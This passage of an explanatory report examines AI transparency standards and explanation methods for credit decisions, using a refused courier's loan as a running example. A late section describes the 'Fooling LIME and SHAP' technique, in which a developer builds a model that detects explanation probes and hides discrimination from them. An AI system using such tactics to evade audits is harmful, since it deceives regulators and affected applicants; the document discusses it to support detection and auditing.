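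Neither example shows how well the procedure works when a manufacturer would prefer a flattering result. The risk assessment that precedes it has had a more realistic trial. *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, combined BS 8611 with another method to examine a robot intended for real hospitals.

### What a pass proves

Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. The bank could comply by publishing a general guide to its scoring, even if it gave the courier no reasons and kept no log. Winfield and colleagues accept that this minimum may be adequate for some harmless systems, but they say a bare claim of compliance would be misleading. They say a company should report its level for every group and use a risk assessment to decide which levels are high enough. This would work for readers who see the full assessment,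 but a customer who sees only "complies with IEEE 7001" on a website would learn almost nothing.

Some of the higher levels also called for techniques that were not ready, because the working group wanted to push designers beyond current practice. In 2021, methods that let a robot answer "why" and "what if" questions were still emerging, and validating systems that learn was a research problem. Winfield and colleagues argue that an assessment is especially valuable when it exposes such gaps, which would otherwise go unrecorded.

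The later text describes every level as technically feasible. For a credit model that has stopped learning, level 4 is easy, because the bank can change an input and run the model again. For more complex systems, a language model can now write a fluent answer to almost any "why" question, but it is hard to ensure that the answer is true, as the standard requires.

A deeper problem is that the levels test whether a feature exists, while the definition of transparency requires information that is meaningful to the recipient. An assessor can confirm that a manual exists without knowing whether any parent understood it. The working group knew that explanations could mislead, and Winfield and colleagues cite research in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model. The group also debated whether a plain log was enough or whether the system should put it in context, which would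 add the system's own interpretation and perhaps its errors.

To find out what people who build such systems thought of the users' levels, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers, including engineers and product managers, and interviewed 22 of them. Each interviewee saw one of the first three levels and one of two examples from the standard, on credit scoring or video moderation. Only four thought the level they saw was appropriate for the example, half thought it would be under certain conditions, and seven rejected it. Everyone who saw the credit example found the proposed level incomplete, unrealistic or unsuited to the situation.

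A product manager in finance objected that applicants also need to know what to do next, and that without this an explanation only justifies the company's decision. A software engineer imagined a malicious colleague who followed the specification exactly but, given several true reasons for a refusal, chose the most offensive one. The engineer also found that he couldn't say whether he had provided "accessible information", as level 1 requires, without knowing who the users were and what they needed.

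Most participants worked in Europe, many came through the lead researcher's networks, and several struggled with the English wording. They were also designers, so the study cannot show what loan applicants would find useful. But the engineer's difficulty matters even if few others share it, because the standard is supposed to produce a yes-or-no answer.

The level numbers on the ladder are also a poor guide to how difficult each level is to provide. Half of the survey respondents who answered the question thought level 2 would be difficult, compared with 11 of 31 for level 3 and 12 of 31 for level 4. A company that averaged its levels into one transparency score would be combining things that are not comparable.

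The users' levels also omit a way to send the lender a correction, an omission that would matter more to the courier. The standard's credit example recommends levels 1 to 3 for applicants and says they should be able to seek redress if information about them is wrong. But the bank could provide all five levels and still have an online form with no field for a receipt.

*Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) criticises IEEE 7001 for setting process-level requirements without specifying a data structure for individual events. Two lenders could therefore both claim to log decisions and still keep records that an investigator couldn't compare. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is generic and hope that others will write more precise versions for fields such as healthcare or self-driving cars; lending would also be a good candidate.

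### Processes, checklists and vocabularies

IEEE 7000, from the same series, regulates how a team works. Its international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), sets out processes for considering ethical values from concept through design. Broadly, the team identifies the people a system will affect, finds out what they value, and turns those values into requirements. If the bank had done this before buying its model, self-employed applicants might have told it that they wanted to be able to correct their files.

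An assessor can check whether a team followed the process, but the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to respect values such as fairness or privacy, so two teams could follow it and build very different systems. The standard works best as a way to discover requirements, which the team then has to make testable.

A third approach is the EU expert group's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a 2020 checklist that organisations use to assess themselves on seven requirements, including transparency and accountability. Critics say such lists encourage people to tick boxes and assume that they have complied. Prégent and Grinbaum (2026), in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, built a training course around ALTAI's requirements and a checklist based on them. They respond to the criticism by having small groups debate the questions and by telling participants that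 the list is deliberately incomplete.

This probably leads to better discussions, but it does not make ALTAI a test. In early pilots, participants had trouble matching the issues they found to the relevant requirements, and Prégent and Grinbaum accept that the match depends partly on the evaluator's judgement. The bank could use ALTAI to notice that applicants have no way to challenge an error, but not to prove that it had fixed the problem.

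Two newer international documents mainly help people describe what they need. ISO/IEC 12792 is a taxonomy of the information that different parties might want about an AI system. The European standards bodies adopted it as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025). Its companion, TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets out what explanations should achieve for different people at each stage of a system's life, and classifies methods of explanation. It lists the "subjects" of a system separately from its users, so the courier and the loan officer fall into different categories. The bank and its supplier could use both documents to agree on terms, but would still have to set their own thresholds.

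A document that promises testable criteria can still leave room for discretion. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), from a Singapore testing initiative, shows a mock assessment of a credit-risk model and lists the transparency criteria the company has not fully met. One of them begins "where possible" and gives protecting intellectual property as a reason for an exception. A supplier with a secrecy clause could use that wording to justify withholding information.

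There is little evidence that companies use these documents. The entry for IEEE 7001 in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* contains no use cases, but users submit these voluntarily, so some may have applied the standard without reporting it. The IEEE (2022) distributes the standard free of charge, so price is not the obstacle, but lack of awareness may be. Of the 22 designers whom Schor and colleagues interviewed, 18 used no standards for the parts of a system that users see, and ten seemed unsure what an official standard was. Those interviews took place in late 2021, before IEEE 7001 was published.

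The other documents have spread mostly among institutions. For example, Danish Standards' *Systems and software engineering* (2022) is a national edition of IEEE 7000. It shows that a standards body adopted the text, but not that a Danish company followed it. ALTAI is still used for training. The IEEE also runs a certification programme, CertifAIEd, with criteria for transparency and accountability. The programme gives companies a commercial reason to have their claims checked.

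### A specification for the loan system

The bank could write a specification before signing with the supplier, as nextVac does before designing its vacuum cleaner. The specification below follows IEEE 7001 but separates applicants from loan officers. It uses the later wording for users and the draft levels for everyone else.

| Group | Level | Reason | Evidence required | Why not higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
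| Applicants | 1 and 3 | They must be able to spot wrong data and see what decided the result | A public guide to the scoring; a refusal letter with the score, cut-off, inputs and deciding factors | An officer can answer "what if" questions for them (4); a single decision needs no continuous explanation (5) |
| Loan officers | 1 to 4 | They must know when to override the model | A guide to its weak spots; practice cases; reasons beside each score; a function that reruns the model with a corrected input | Each application is a separate event, so a running commentary (5) would add little |
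| Public | 2 | People should know before they apply that a model will score them | A notice on the application form; a page on what data the bank stores and why | The model collects nothing from bystanders |
| Certifiers and regulators | 3, plus a training-data record | They must check the model's accuracy and compare its treatment of different groups | A validation report; a test copy of the model; a description of whose repayment records trained it | A test copy shows how the model treats each group, which its source code would not readily reveal |
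| Investigators | 4 | They must be able to reconstruct one refusal | A time-stamped log in an open format, with the inputs, model version, score, cut-off, officer's screen and reasons | Thirty inputs fit on one page, so special viewing tools (5) are unnecessary |
| Expert advisers, including the ombudsman's | 3 | They must be able to judge the human choices behind the refusal | Quality certification; a risk assessment; the credit committee's reasons for the cut-off and for buying the model | A dispute over one loan does not need a complete audit trail of every governance process (4) |

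This departs from the standard's credit example, which also gives applicants level 2. Few people would work through interactive training to apply for one loan, and one designer in the credit interviews saw no point in building a simulator for them. Another preferred level 2 to level 3 because level 2 informs people before they hand over their data. The guide and the notice on the form would also inform them beforehand, with less effort.

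The bank also needs pass conditions, because without them the supplier could meet the table's requirements with a useless letter. Open Provenance has published a demonstration letter that tells a fictional customer her score of 698 fell below the threshold of 739, and lists the missed and late payments that affected it. This letter would easily meet level 3, but it identifies the payments by record number. A customer reading it on paper would also need the creditor's name and the date to recognise a mistake.

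Three tests would cover most of the courier's case:

1. The bank plants a false debt in 20 test applications that would otherwise succeed. Every refusal letter must name the debt, and every rerun without it must bring the score back under the cut-off.
2. Someone outside the lending team picks 20 past refusals and reruns them from the log. Every score must match the original.
3. People who have never seen the system read a letter containing a planted error about a fictional applicant, along with the applicant's true circumstances. An agreed share of them must find the error.

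The first two have obvious pass marks, but the bank has to choose one for the third, preferably before it sees any results. Such a measure is practical, as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority used a similar one in *Credit where credit is due* (2025). It scored participants on how many of five credit profiles they judged correctly, including cases in which wrong input data had caused an error.

One requirement has to come from outside the standard. The refusal letter must tell applicants where to send evidence of a mistake, and an officer must rerun the model with the corrected data by a fixed deadline, perhaps five working days. An inspector can test this by submitting a receipt as evidence and timing the reply.

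## Choosing how to explain a single decision

The specification for the courier's bank requires a refusal letter to name any input whose correction alone would have reversed the decision. The bank's engineers could explain a refusal in several other ways, and two correct explanations of the same refusal can give different reasons because they answer different questions.

The supplier's network is too large to work through by hand, so a smaller, invented score is more useful for comparing the methods:

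score = 0.05 × income − 0.08 × debt ratio + 0.1 × years at address

Income is in thousands of euros a year, and the debt ratio is the percentage of income spent on debt repayments. Higher scores are better here, unlike with the courier's 0.23, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 1. An applicant who earns €30,000, spends 20 per cent of it on repayments and has lived at the same address for two years scores 1.5 − 1.6 + 0.2 = 0.1, so the lender rejects the application.

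### Reading the model itself

This score is an interpretable model, so its formula serves as the explanation. People can use it to see how the lender treats any applicant, including future ones. Someone planning to borrow next year can see that an extra €1,000 of income adds 0.05 to the score.

A computer can learn models of this kind from data. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes the task as choosing the model *f* that minimises

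(share of training cases that *f* gets wrong) + λ × (size of *f*)

Size might be the number of rules or terms. With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. A variant for scorecards limits each coefficient to a whole number between −10 and 10, so staff can add up points by hand. These problems are hard to solve exactly, although Rudin reports that newer algorithms can handle a moderate number of inputs within minutes.

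Even a readable formula is not enough to identify which input was "the reason" for a refusal. The applicant's income added 1.5 to the score, which sounds like a point in favour, but most people would say that a low income counted against this applicant, because they are comparing the applicant with somebody who earns more.

### SHAP: dividing up the difference

SHAP makes that comparison explicit. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted it from Shapley values, a method in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In its simplest form it works like this:

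1. Choose a reference person, and start with that person's score.
2. Replace the reference person's inputs with the applicant's, one at a time, and note how much each replacement changes the score.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of replacement, and average the changes for each input.

As a formula, the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ w(S) × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

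Here *d* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs other than *i*. The term v(S) is the score of a hypothetical person with the applicant's values for the inputs in *S* and the reference person's values for the rest. The weight w(S) is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*.

Suppose the reference person earns €40,000, has a debt ratio of 15 and has lived at the same address for five years, which gives a score of 1.3. Replacing the income lowers the score to 0.8, replacing the debt ratio lowers it to 0.4, and replacing the years at the address lowers it to 0.1. The shares are −0.5 for income, −0.4 for debt and −0.3 for years, which add up to the difference of −1.2. The order of replacement does not affect the shares here because the score is a sum. Each share is the input's coefficient multiplied by the difference between the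 two people's values for that input.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among explanations that add up shares in this way, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The shares must sum to the model's output, an absent input must get a share of zero, and if the model changes so that an input contributes more, its share must not fall. The result applies only after somebody has decided what an "absent" input means.

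If the reference person instead earns €30,000, has a debt ratio of 10 and has lived at the same address for five years, the starting score is 1.2. The shares are then 0 for income, −0.8 for debt and −0.3 for years at the address. Income was the largest reason in the first explanation but contributes nothing in this one, although the model, the applicant and the method are the same.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list "Compared to what?" among the choices that users rarely see, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. A lender could exploit the choice of comparison by picking a reference person who shares the characteristic it wants to leave out of the explanation. The US commentary on Regulation B leaves less room for this, because one of its accepted methods compares the applicant with people who only just passed.

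The bank could also average the results over many reference people, or fill in the missing inputs with values typical of people who otherwise resemble the applicant. The second option is closer to Lundberg and Lee's definition, but it can give a share to an input the model never uses. For example, if postcode predicts income, learning the postcode changes the expected score even if the model ignores postcode. The two approaches agree in general only when the inputs are independent, which income and debt rarely are.

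Calculating the shares exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Three inputs form eight sets, but the courier's 30 form more than a billion, so software estimates the shares from a sample of the sets.

### LIME: a straight line near the applicant

LIME approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate near a particular case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the simple model *g* that minimises

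Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The software generates many variations *z* on the applicant *x* and runs the original model *f* on each. It gives more weight to variations closer to the applicant, measured by the distance *D*, and then fits a line through the results. The penalty Ω keeps the explanation short, for instance by allowing at most five inputs.

On the invented score, LIME without the penalty would recover the coefficients 0.05, −0.08 and 0.1, because the model is already linear. These coefficients show how the score responds to small changes around this applicant. They do not rank the reasons, because "years at address" has the largest coefficient only because a year is a bigger unit than €1,000. Measured in months, its coefficient would be about 0.008. Practitioners therefore put the inputs on a common scale first, and the choice of scale also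 affects the explanation.

For a curved model such as the supplier's network, the width of the neighbourhood, σ, matters too. A narrow neighbourhood may miss the point at which the decision changes, while a wide one can average over regions where the model behaves differently. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model curves sharply close to the case, there may be no straight line that describes it faithfully. They suggest measuring how well the line fits and showing the user the result. Without this figure, a letter listing LIME's reasons would omit the best available warning that those reasons may not reflect how the model behaves.

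LIME was useful to developers from the start. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, 99 per cent of them in the atheism group. A developer who saw this would know not to trust the accuracy figure.

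LIME and SHAP are closely related. Lundberg and Lee show that LIME's line-fitting calculates Shapley values when it uses particular weights and no penalty. The original LIME uses different weights, so its shares need not add up to the model's output.

### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that would have worked

SHAP and LIME explanations don't include the lender's cut-off, so an applicant who learns that debt contributed −0.4 can't tell whether a lower debt would have been enough for approval.

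Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, propose finding the closest alternative applicant *x′* who would have received the desired score *y′*. The computer minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real applicant. The program raises λ in steps until the score is close enough to the target.

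The refused applicant needs another 0.9 points. An income of €48,000 would supply them, as would a debt ratio of 8.75 or 11 years at the same address. Which of these counts as closest depends on how the lender measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input *k* usually varies between people. If it is 10 for income, 5 for the debt ratio and 3 for years, then the distances are 18/10 = 1.8 for income, 11.25/5 = 2.25 for the debt ratio and 9/3 = 3 for years, so the letter would suggest the higher income. If the lender squared each term before adding them, the closest alternative would change all three inputs, to an income of €39,000, a debt ratio of 16.4 and about 3.6 years at the address. Wachter and colleagues prefer the unsquared version because it usually changes only a few inputs, which makes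 the result easier to understand.

A poorly chosen distance measure can produce nonsensical suggestions. Wachter and colleagues tried their method on a small neural network that predicted law students' grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. With a simple squared distance, and race restricted to its two real values, the suggested changes included earlier grade averages of 8.4 and −1.6. Rescaling the inputs fixed this. For the Black students, the closest alternative then also changed their race to white, which showed that the predictions depended on race. However, an explanation that doesn't mention race is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

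The method also treats inputs as independent, which can mislead people who want to act on the result. The refused applicant spends €6,000 a year on repayments. If their income rose and the repayments stayed the same, their debt ratio would fall too, and an income of €40,000 would be enough (2.0 − 1.2 + 0.2 = 1). The letter's figure of €48,000 is correct about the model but overstates the income the applicant needs.

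Wachter and colleagues defend the simplification partly because it suits someone checking for mistakes. An entry in a credit file can be wrong without any change in the rest of the person's finances, as with the courier's settled debt.

### When neither change is enough

Suppose the lender adds a rule that approves people only if their income is high and their debt is low. Count approval as 1 and refusal as 0, and compare an applicant who fails both conditions with a reference person who meets both.

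Whichever input changes first, income or debt, accounts for the whole drop from 1 to 0, and changing the other then makes no further difference. SHAP averages the two orders and gives each input −0.5. The applicant might reasonably conclude that fixing one of them would get them halfway to a loan, but the application would still be refused. LIME could report that neither input matters, because every variation close to this applicant also ends in refusal.

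Only a counterfactual that changes both inputs shows how to reverse the result. The specification for the courier's bank has a gap because its letter lists only inputs whose correction alone would reverse the result, so an applicant with two wrong entries might receive an empty list. The bank could close most of the gap by also testing pairs of inputs, and 30 inputs make only 435 pairs.

| Method | Question | Answer for the invented applicant, without the added rule | What somebody must choose |
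|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | How does the lender score anyone? | The formula and the cut-off of 1 | How simple the model must be |
| SHAP | How much of the gap between this applicant and a reference is due to each input? | −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, or 0, −0.8 and −0.3 | The reference, and what "absent" means |
| LIME | How does the score respond to changes near this applicant? | 0.05, −0.08 and 0.1 per unit | The neighbourhood, the scale and the length |
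| Counterfactual | What is the smallest change that would have led to approval? | Income of 48, or a debt ratio of 8.75 | The distance, and which inputs may change |

A more recent approach, in *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), uses a system's past outputs to look for the inputs that best predict what it will do. This suits systems that outsiders can't query freely, whereas by default SHAP needs 500 extra runs of the model for each explanation and LIME needs 5,000. In one example, a model gave a 30-year-old a 0.235 probability of diabetes. Age raised that figure according to SHAP and lowered it according to *Rule of Thumb*.

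Both can be right, because knowing someone's age may help an outsider predict the output even if changing the age inside the model moves the output the opposite way. An auditor investigating a secretive lender might well want to know what predicts its refusals. But if the bank used this method in its own letter, it could name a factor the model never used, and the EU's Court of Justice requires an account of the procedure "actually applied".

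### What an explanation cannot prove

A correct explanation may still give a customer no grounds for having a decision reversed. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) examine what someone can infer when an explanation seems absurd. Suppose LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved a refused applicant's chances. Common sense suggests it shouldn't, and if this intuition is correct, the model must be inaccurate for some inputs close to this applicant's. But most models are wrong for some inputs, and the refusal could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar limits for counterfactuals and Anchors, a method that finds a short if-then rule under which the decision rarely changes.

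They identify three kinds of evidence that would give a lender reason, by its own standards, to reverse its decision. The first is a wrong input whose correction changes the result, as in the courier's case. The second is relevant information the model never received, such as a signed two-year delivery contract. The third is disagreement between equally good models.

Networks can disagree because training depends partly on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. If the supplier trained 100 equally well-supported networks and 30 of them would have approved an applicant, the estimated chance that the refusal was wrong, given that person's data, is at least 30 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this figure and let people rerun the model with different inputs. An applicant could use the figure to ask for a human review, and none of the four methods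 in the table would justify such a review by itself.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin thinks that, for decisions with serious consequences, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. Her main argument is that if an explanation matched the original model perfectly, the organisation could use the explanation instead of the model. An explanation that is simpler than the model must therefore be wrong in some cases, and the person reading it can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

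An explanation can reproduce a model's outputs without reflecting how the model computes them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so the approximation could fit well even if COMPAS never used race directly.

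This argument is strongest against methods that approximate a model and weaker against a plain statement about one decision. If the bank says the courier's score would have been 0.18 without the debt, anyone with access to the model can rerun it and confirm the figure exactly, however opaque the network is.

Rudin also objects to counterfactuals because people often need to combine a score with facts outside the database. The COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who doesn't know this can't adjust for it. Likewise, if the courier showed her loan officer a new delivery contract, the officer would not know how far to lower the score of 0.23. With a scorecard, the officer could see at once that the model did not include future income.

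Complexity also creates more chances for error. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, some of which staff type in by hand. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, independently of the others, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one mistake. The figure would be 26 per cent for the courier's 30 inputs and 3 per cent for a model with three.

Rudin calls it a myth that opaque models are more accurate, the usual argument for using them, when the data consist of meaningful columns such as age and income. A rule list with three conditions, based on age, sex and past offences, predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked contest entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead entered an interpretable model, which won a prize. She reports that it performed as well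 as the black boxes.

She also offers a reason to expect such results. When data are limited, many different models usually fit them about equally well. The larger and more varied this collection of models, called a Rashomon set, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. A lender with many models that fit equally well therefore probably has a readable option. Some of its refusals also depend on which model it happened to pick, and Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to report this disagreement between models.

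Rudin herself says that experts designed COMPAS without standard machine learning, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Comparing the three rules with COMPAS therefore shows that courts could do without a long, secret questionnaire, but not that a short list of rules can match a neural network.

### Is there a trade-off with accuracy?

Evidence from before and after Rudin's paper suggests that the gap varies widely. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieved more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends starting with a simple model and adding complexity only if that brings a measurable gain.

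*XNNTab* (2025) compared methods on seven tabular datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. Logistic regression, an old and readable method, scored 0.701 on one dataset, against 0.716 for XGBoost, a popular opaque method. On another dataset, logistic regression scored 0.224 and XGBoost scored 0.638. A new network designed to be interpretable scored 0.700 and 0.634, close to XGBoost on both. Someone who looked only at the logistic regression results could therefore find support for either side of the argument over whether interpretable models are less accurate.

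Larger comparisons favour opaque models more clearly. *TabArena* (2025) rates methods using the Elo system from chess. The best version of the explainable boosting machine, an interpretable method that adds up the separate effects of each input and some pairs of inputs, scored 1,292, while a tuned ensemble of neural networks scored 1,569. On the usual chess scale, the interpretable method would lose to the ensemble in about five comparisons out of six. Ratings reflect how often a method wins, not by how much, so many of those losses could be tiny.

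Opaque methods have also improved. Tabular foundation models, which are trained on many tables before being applied to the user's own, now perform much better than the methods Rudin was discussing. *TabAbax* (2026) reports ratings for two of these models, 1,957 for Kumo-Tabular and 1,859 for TabPFN-3.5, among 99 methods. These ratings are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the set of methods compared has changed.

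Interpretable methods can gain some of the predictive strength of foundation models. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) uses a foundation model to find past cases similar to the new one, then fits a simple formula that makes the prediction. Over 386 evaluations, this method scored an average of 1.1 percentage points below a leading foundation model. If a lender with 10,000 applicants saw the same gap in accuracy, it would make about 110 more wrong predictions, some of them about people who would have repaid.

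But this method gives each applicant their own formula. The courier could check how her debt entered the sum, but she couldn't have known the formula before applying. The prediction is more transparent, but the process that produces the formula is partly opaque. Eisenberg and colleagues concede that the shares the method reports do not explain how her data affected the choice of similar cases or the coefficients.

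Researchers have not settled which interpretable method to use. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods on 216 data sets. For yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default, no method was consistently best, and none of the data set properties they measured reliably predicted which method would perform best. Methods that searched for the simplest structure also took much longer to train. Billa and colleagues did not test opaque models, so their results do not establish whether there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, although they cite another comparison as strong evidence against one.

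Other replies to Rudin concern practice. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that nobody can retrofit an interpretable model to an existing system. It also reports a study in two areas of public policy which found that interpretable models were not necessarily easier for people to explain than black boxes. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that courts may need an explanation of a model long after it made a decision, and repeats a warning that somebody has to verify claims that a model is "inherently interpretable". A scorecard with 300 rules, for example, should not be assumed to be interpretable.

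If the bank switched to a scorecard tomorrow, future applicants would benefit, but the bank would still have to explain to the courier what the network did with her file. Rudin's advice about new purchases therefore still largely holds despite the replies. She proposes banning opaque models from some high-stakes uses when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder proposal is to make organisations report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The bank could adopt the milder rule voluntarily by asking the supplier for the accuracy of both kinds of model before it signs. It would then know whether the network was more accurate for its own customers, and by how much.

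### Scoring the methods against the AI Act

A bank that already has an opaque model may want to know which explanation method best fits its legal duties. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) scored ten methods that work with any model.

They first rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties in three groups: faithfulness, robustness and complexity. For each part of the AI Act, they then judged which properties the law requires. Within a group *p*, the score of method *a* under article *r* is a weighted average:

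w(p) = Σ λₛ × Score(a, s) / Σ λₛ

The weight λₛ is 1 if property *s* is mandatory, 0.75 if it is preferable and 0.5 if it is partly required. The overall score is the unweighted average of the group scores. A method gets zero if it produces the wrong kind of explanation, such as an account of one case when the law requires documentation of the whole model.

For Article 86, the right to an explanation of an individual decision, SHAP has two ratings of 5 for faithfulness, two of 4 for robustness, and one of 3 for brevity. Dividing by 5 gives scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.6 for the three groups, which average 0.80.

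| Part of the AI Act | Highest | Next | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 86: explanations for affected people | SHAP, 0.80 | Anchors, 0.68 | RuleSHAP, 0.67 |
| Articles 13–14: information for deployers and overseers | SHAP, 0.84 | RuleSHAP, 0.70 | PDP, 0.65 |
| Article 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | SHAP, 0.76 | RuleSHAP, 0.73 | PDP, 0.70 |

Partial dependence plots (PDP) show how the average prediction changes with one input. RuleSHAP, which uses Shapley values to build if-then rules, and DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, both score 0.67 for Article 86. LIME scores 0.40 by the same formula, mainly because its random sampling can give different answers on different runs.

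The scores are less objective than they look. Sovrano and colleagues had ChatGPT draft them, then revised every one after reading the literature. They did not measure the methods on a common set of models, and they say the scores do not prove compliance. Interpreting the law also took judgment. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations, and one co-author, a legal expert, inferred from this and related sources that an explanation must be stable.

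They tested small changes in the legal weights, and the rankings stayed the same. They did not vary the ratings, which matter more. DiCE has a rating of 1 for stability because its search starts from random points. But a bank that tries correcting each of 30 inputs in turn will get the same answer every time. If its counterfactuals earned a 4 for stability and kept DiCE's other ratings, they would score 0.80 instead of DiCE's 0.67, level with SHAP.

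Sovrano and colleagues also left out interpretable models used to make the decision itself, so a bank can't use the ranking to judge whether it should have bought an opaque model. The ranking doesn't measure whether an explanation helps the person who receives it.

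## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and useful

A bank needs to test separately whether an explanation is faithful to the model, whether it helps people make better judgments, and whether someone could use it to get a wrong decision reversed. A refusal letter could describe the model's behaviour accurately and still leave the courier unable to spot the settled debt. It could also be clear and persuasive but name a factor that made no difference to her score.

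### When methods disagree

One way to check a feature attribution is to run a second method and see whether the results match. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Of these, 22 routinely ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a refused loan for which one explanation showed a bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it favouring approval.

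The interviewees didn't mind that the numbers differed, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. They cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the result. Krishna and colleagues based six measures of agreement on these concerns. Suppose one method's top three reasons for the courier's score are the debt, her short trading history and her card balance, all raising the risk. Another method lists the debt, the card balance and her income, with the debt raising the risk but the card balance lowering it. Two of the three inputs appear on both lists, so feature agreement is 2/3. Only the debt has the same position on both lists, so rank agreement is 1/3. Sign agreement is also 1/3, because the debt is the only shared input with the same direction on both.

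The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted COMPAS risk scores from seven facts about a defendant, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, a widely used dataset with 20 inputs for each of 1,000 loan applicants. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression.

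In a separate study, 25 practitioners and researchers compared pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 86 per cent of responses, they either resolved the conflict between the explanations by an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve it.

Two explanations can disagree without either being false, because the methods behind them measure different things. Nor does agreement prove that the explanations are faithful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train a model so that explanation methods agree more often, which lets the developer control how much they disagree. A supplier could use this to produce charts that are reassuringly consistent because of how it trained the model.

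### Models built to deceive

Many of the altered records that LIME and SHAP feed to a model don't resemble any real person. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how a dishonest developer could exploit this:

1. Build a discriminatory model, such as one that decides on race alone.
2. Generate altered records in the way LIME or SHAP would, and train a second model to tell them apart from real ones.
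3. Apply the discriminatory model to records that look real, and a harmless model to all the others.

Real applicants would get the discriminatory decision, while the explanation method would mostly be testing the harmless model. The researchers built classifiers like this from data on defendants, local crime and loan applicants, and found that LIME and SHAP could make the classifiers look harmless.

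The attack requires deliberate fraud, so it is not evidence that ordinary explanations are false. But it means that a regulator should not clear a secretive supplier's model based on a SHAP chart alone. Researchers are still working on defences, for example in *SHLIME* (2025). A simpler precaution is to test the model on realistic records. For example, a regulator can take a real applicant's file, change only the recorded sex and rerun the model. A rigged model would find this much harder to recognise as a test.

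### Explanations from an opponent

A bank can also mislead people without fraud by choosing among several defensible explanations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal to someone who may challenge it. Such a bank has little incentive to reveal a weakness, and it controls the model, the explanation method and its settings, and the reference data.

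These choices give whoever produces the explanation a lot of discretion. On the German Credit dataset, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person when they used a common type of opaque model. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one model also worked on another model that had made the same decision. On breast cancer data, they compared a classifier that was 96 per cent accurate with one trained on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so an explanation can look sensible even when the model has learned nothing useful.

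They conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the bank's explanations. An examiner has to query the model to check whether an explanation matches it, and an examiner who can query the model can look for discrimination or errors directly. This is good advice for a regulator, but it is less help to the courier, who cannot query the model and would not know what to look for until somebody told her that the debt had mattered.

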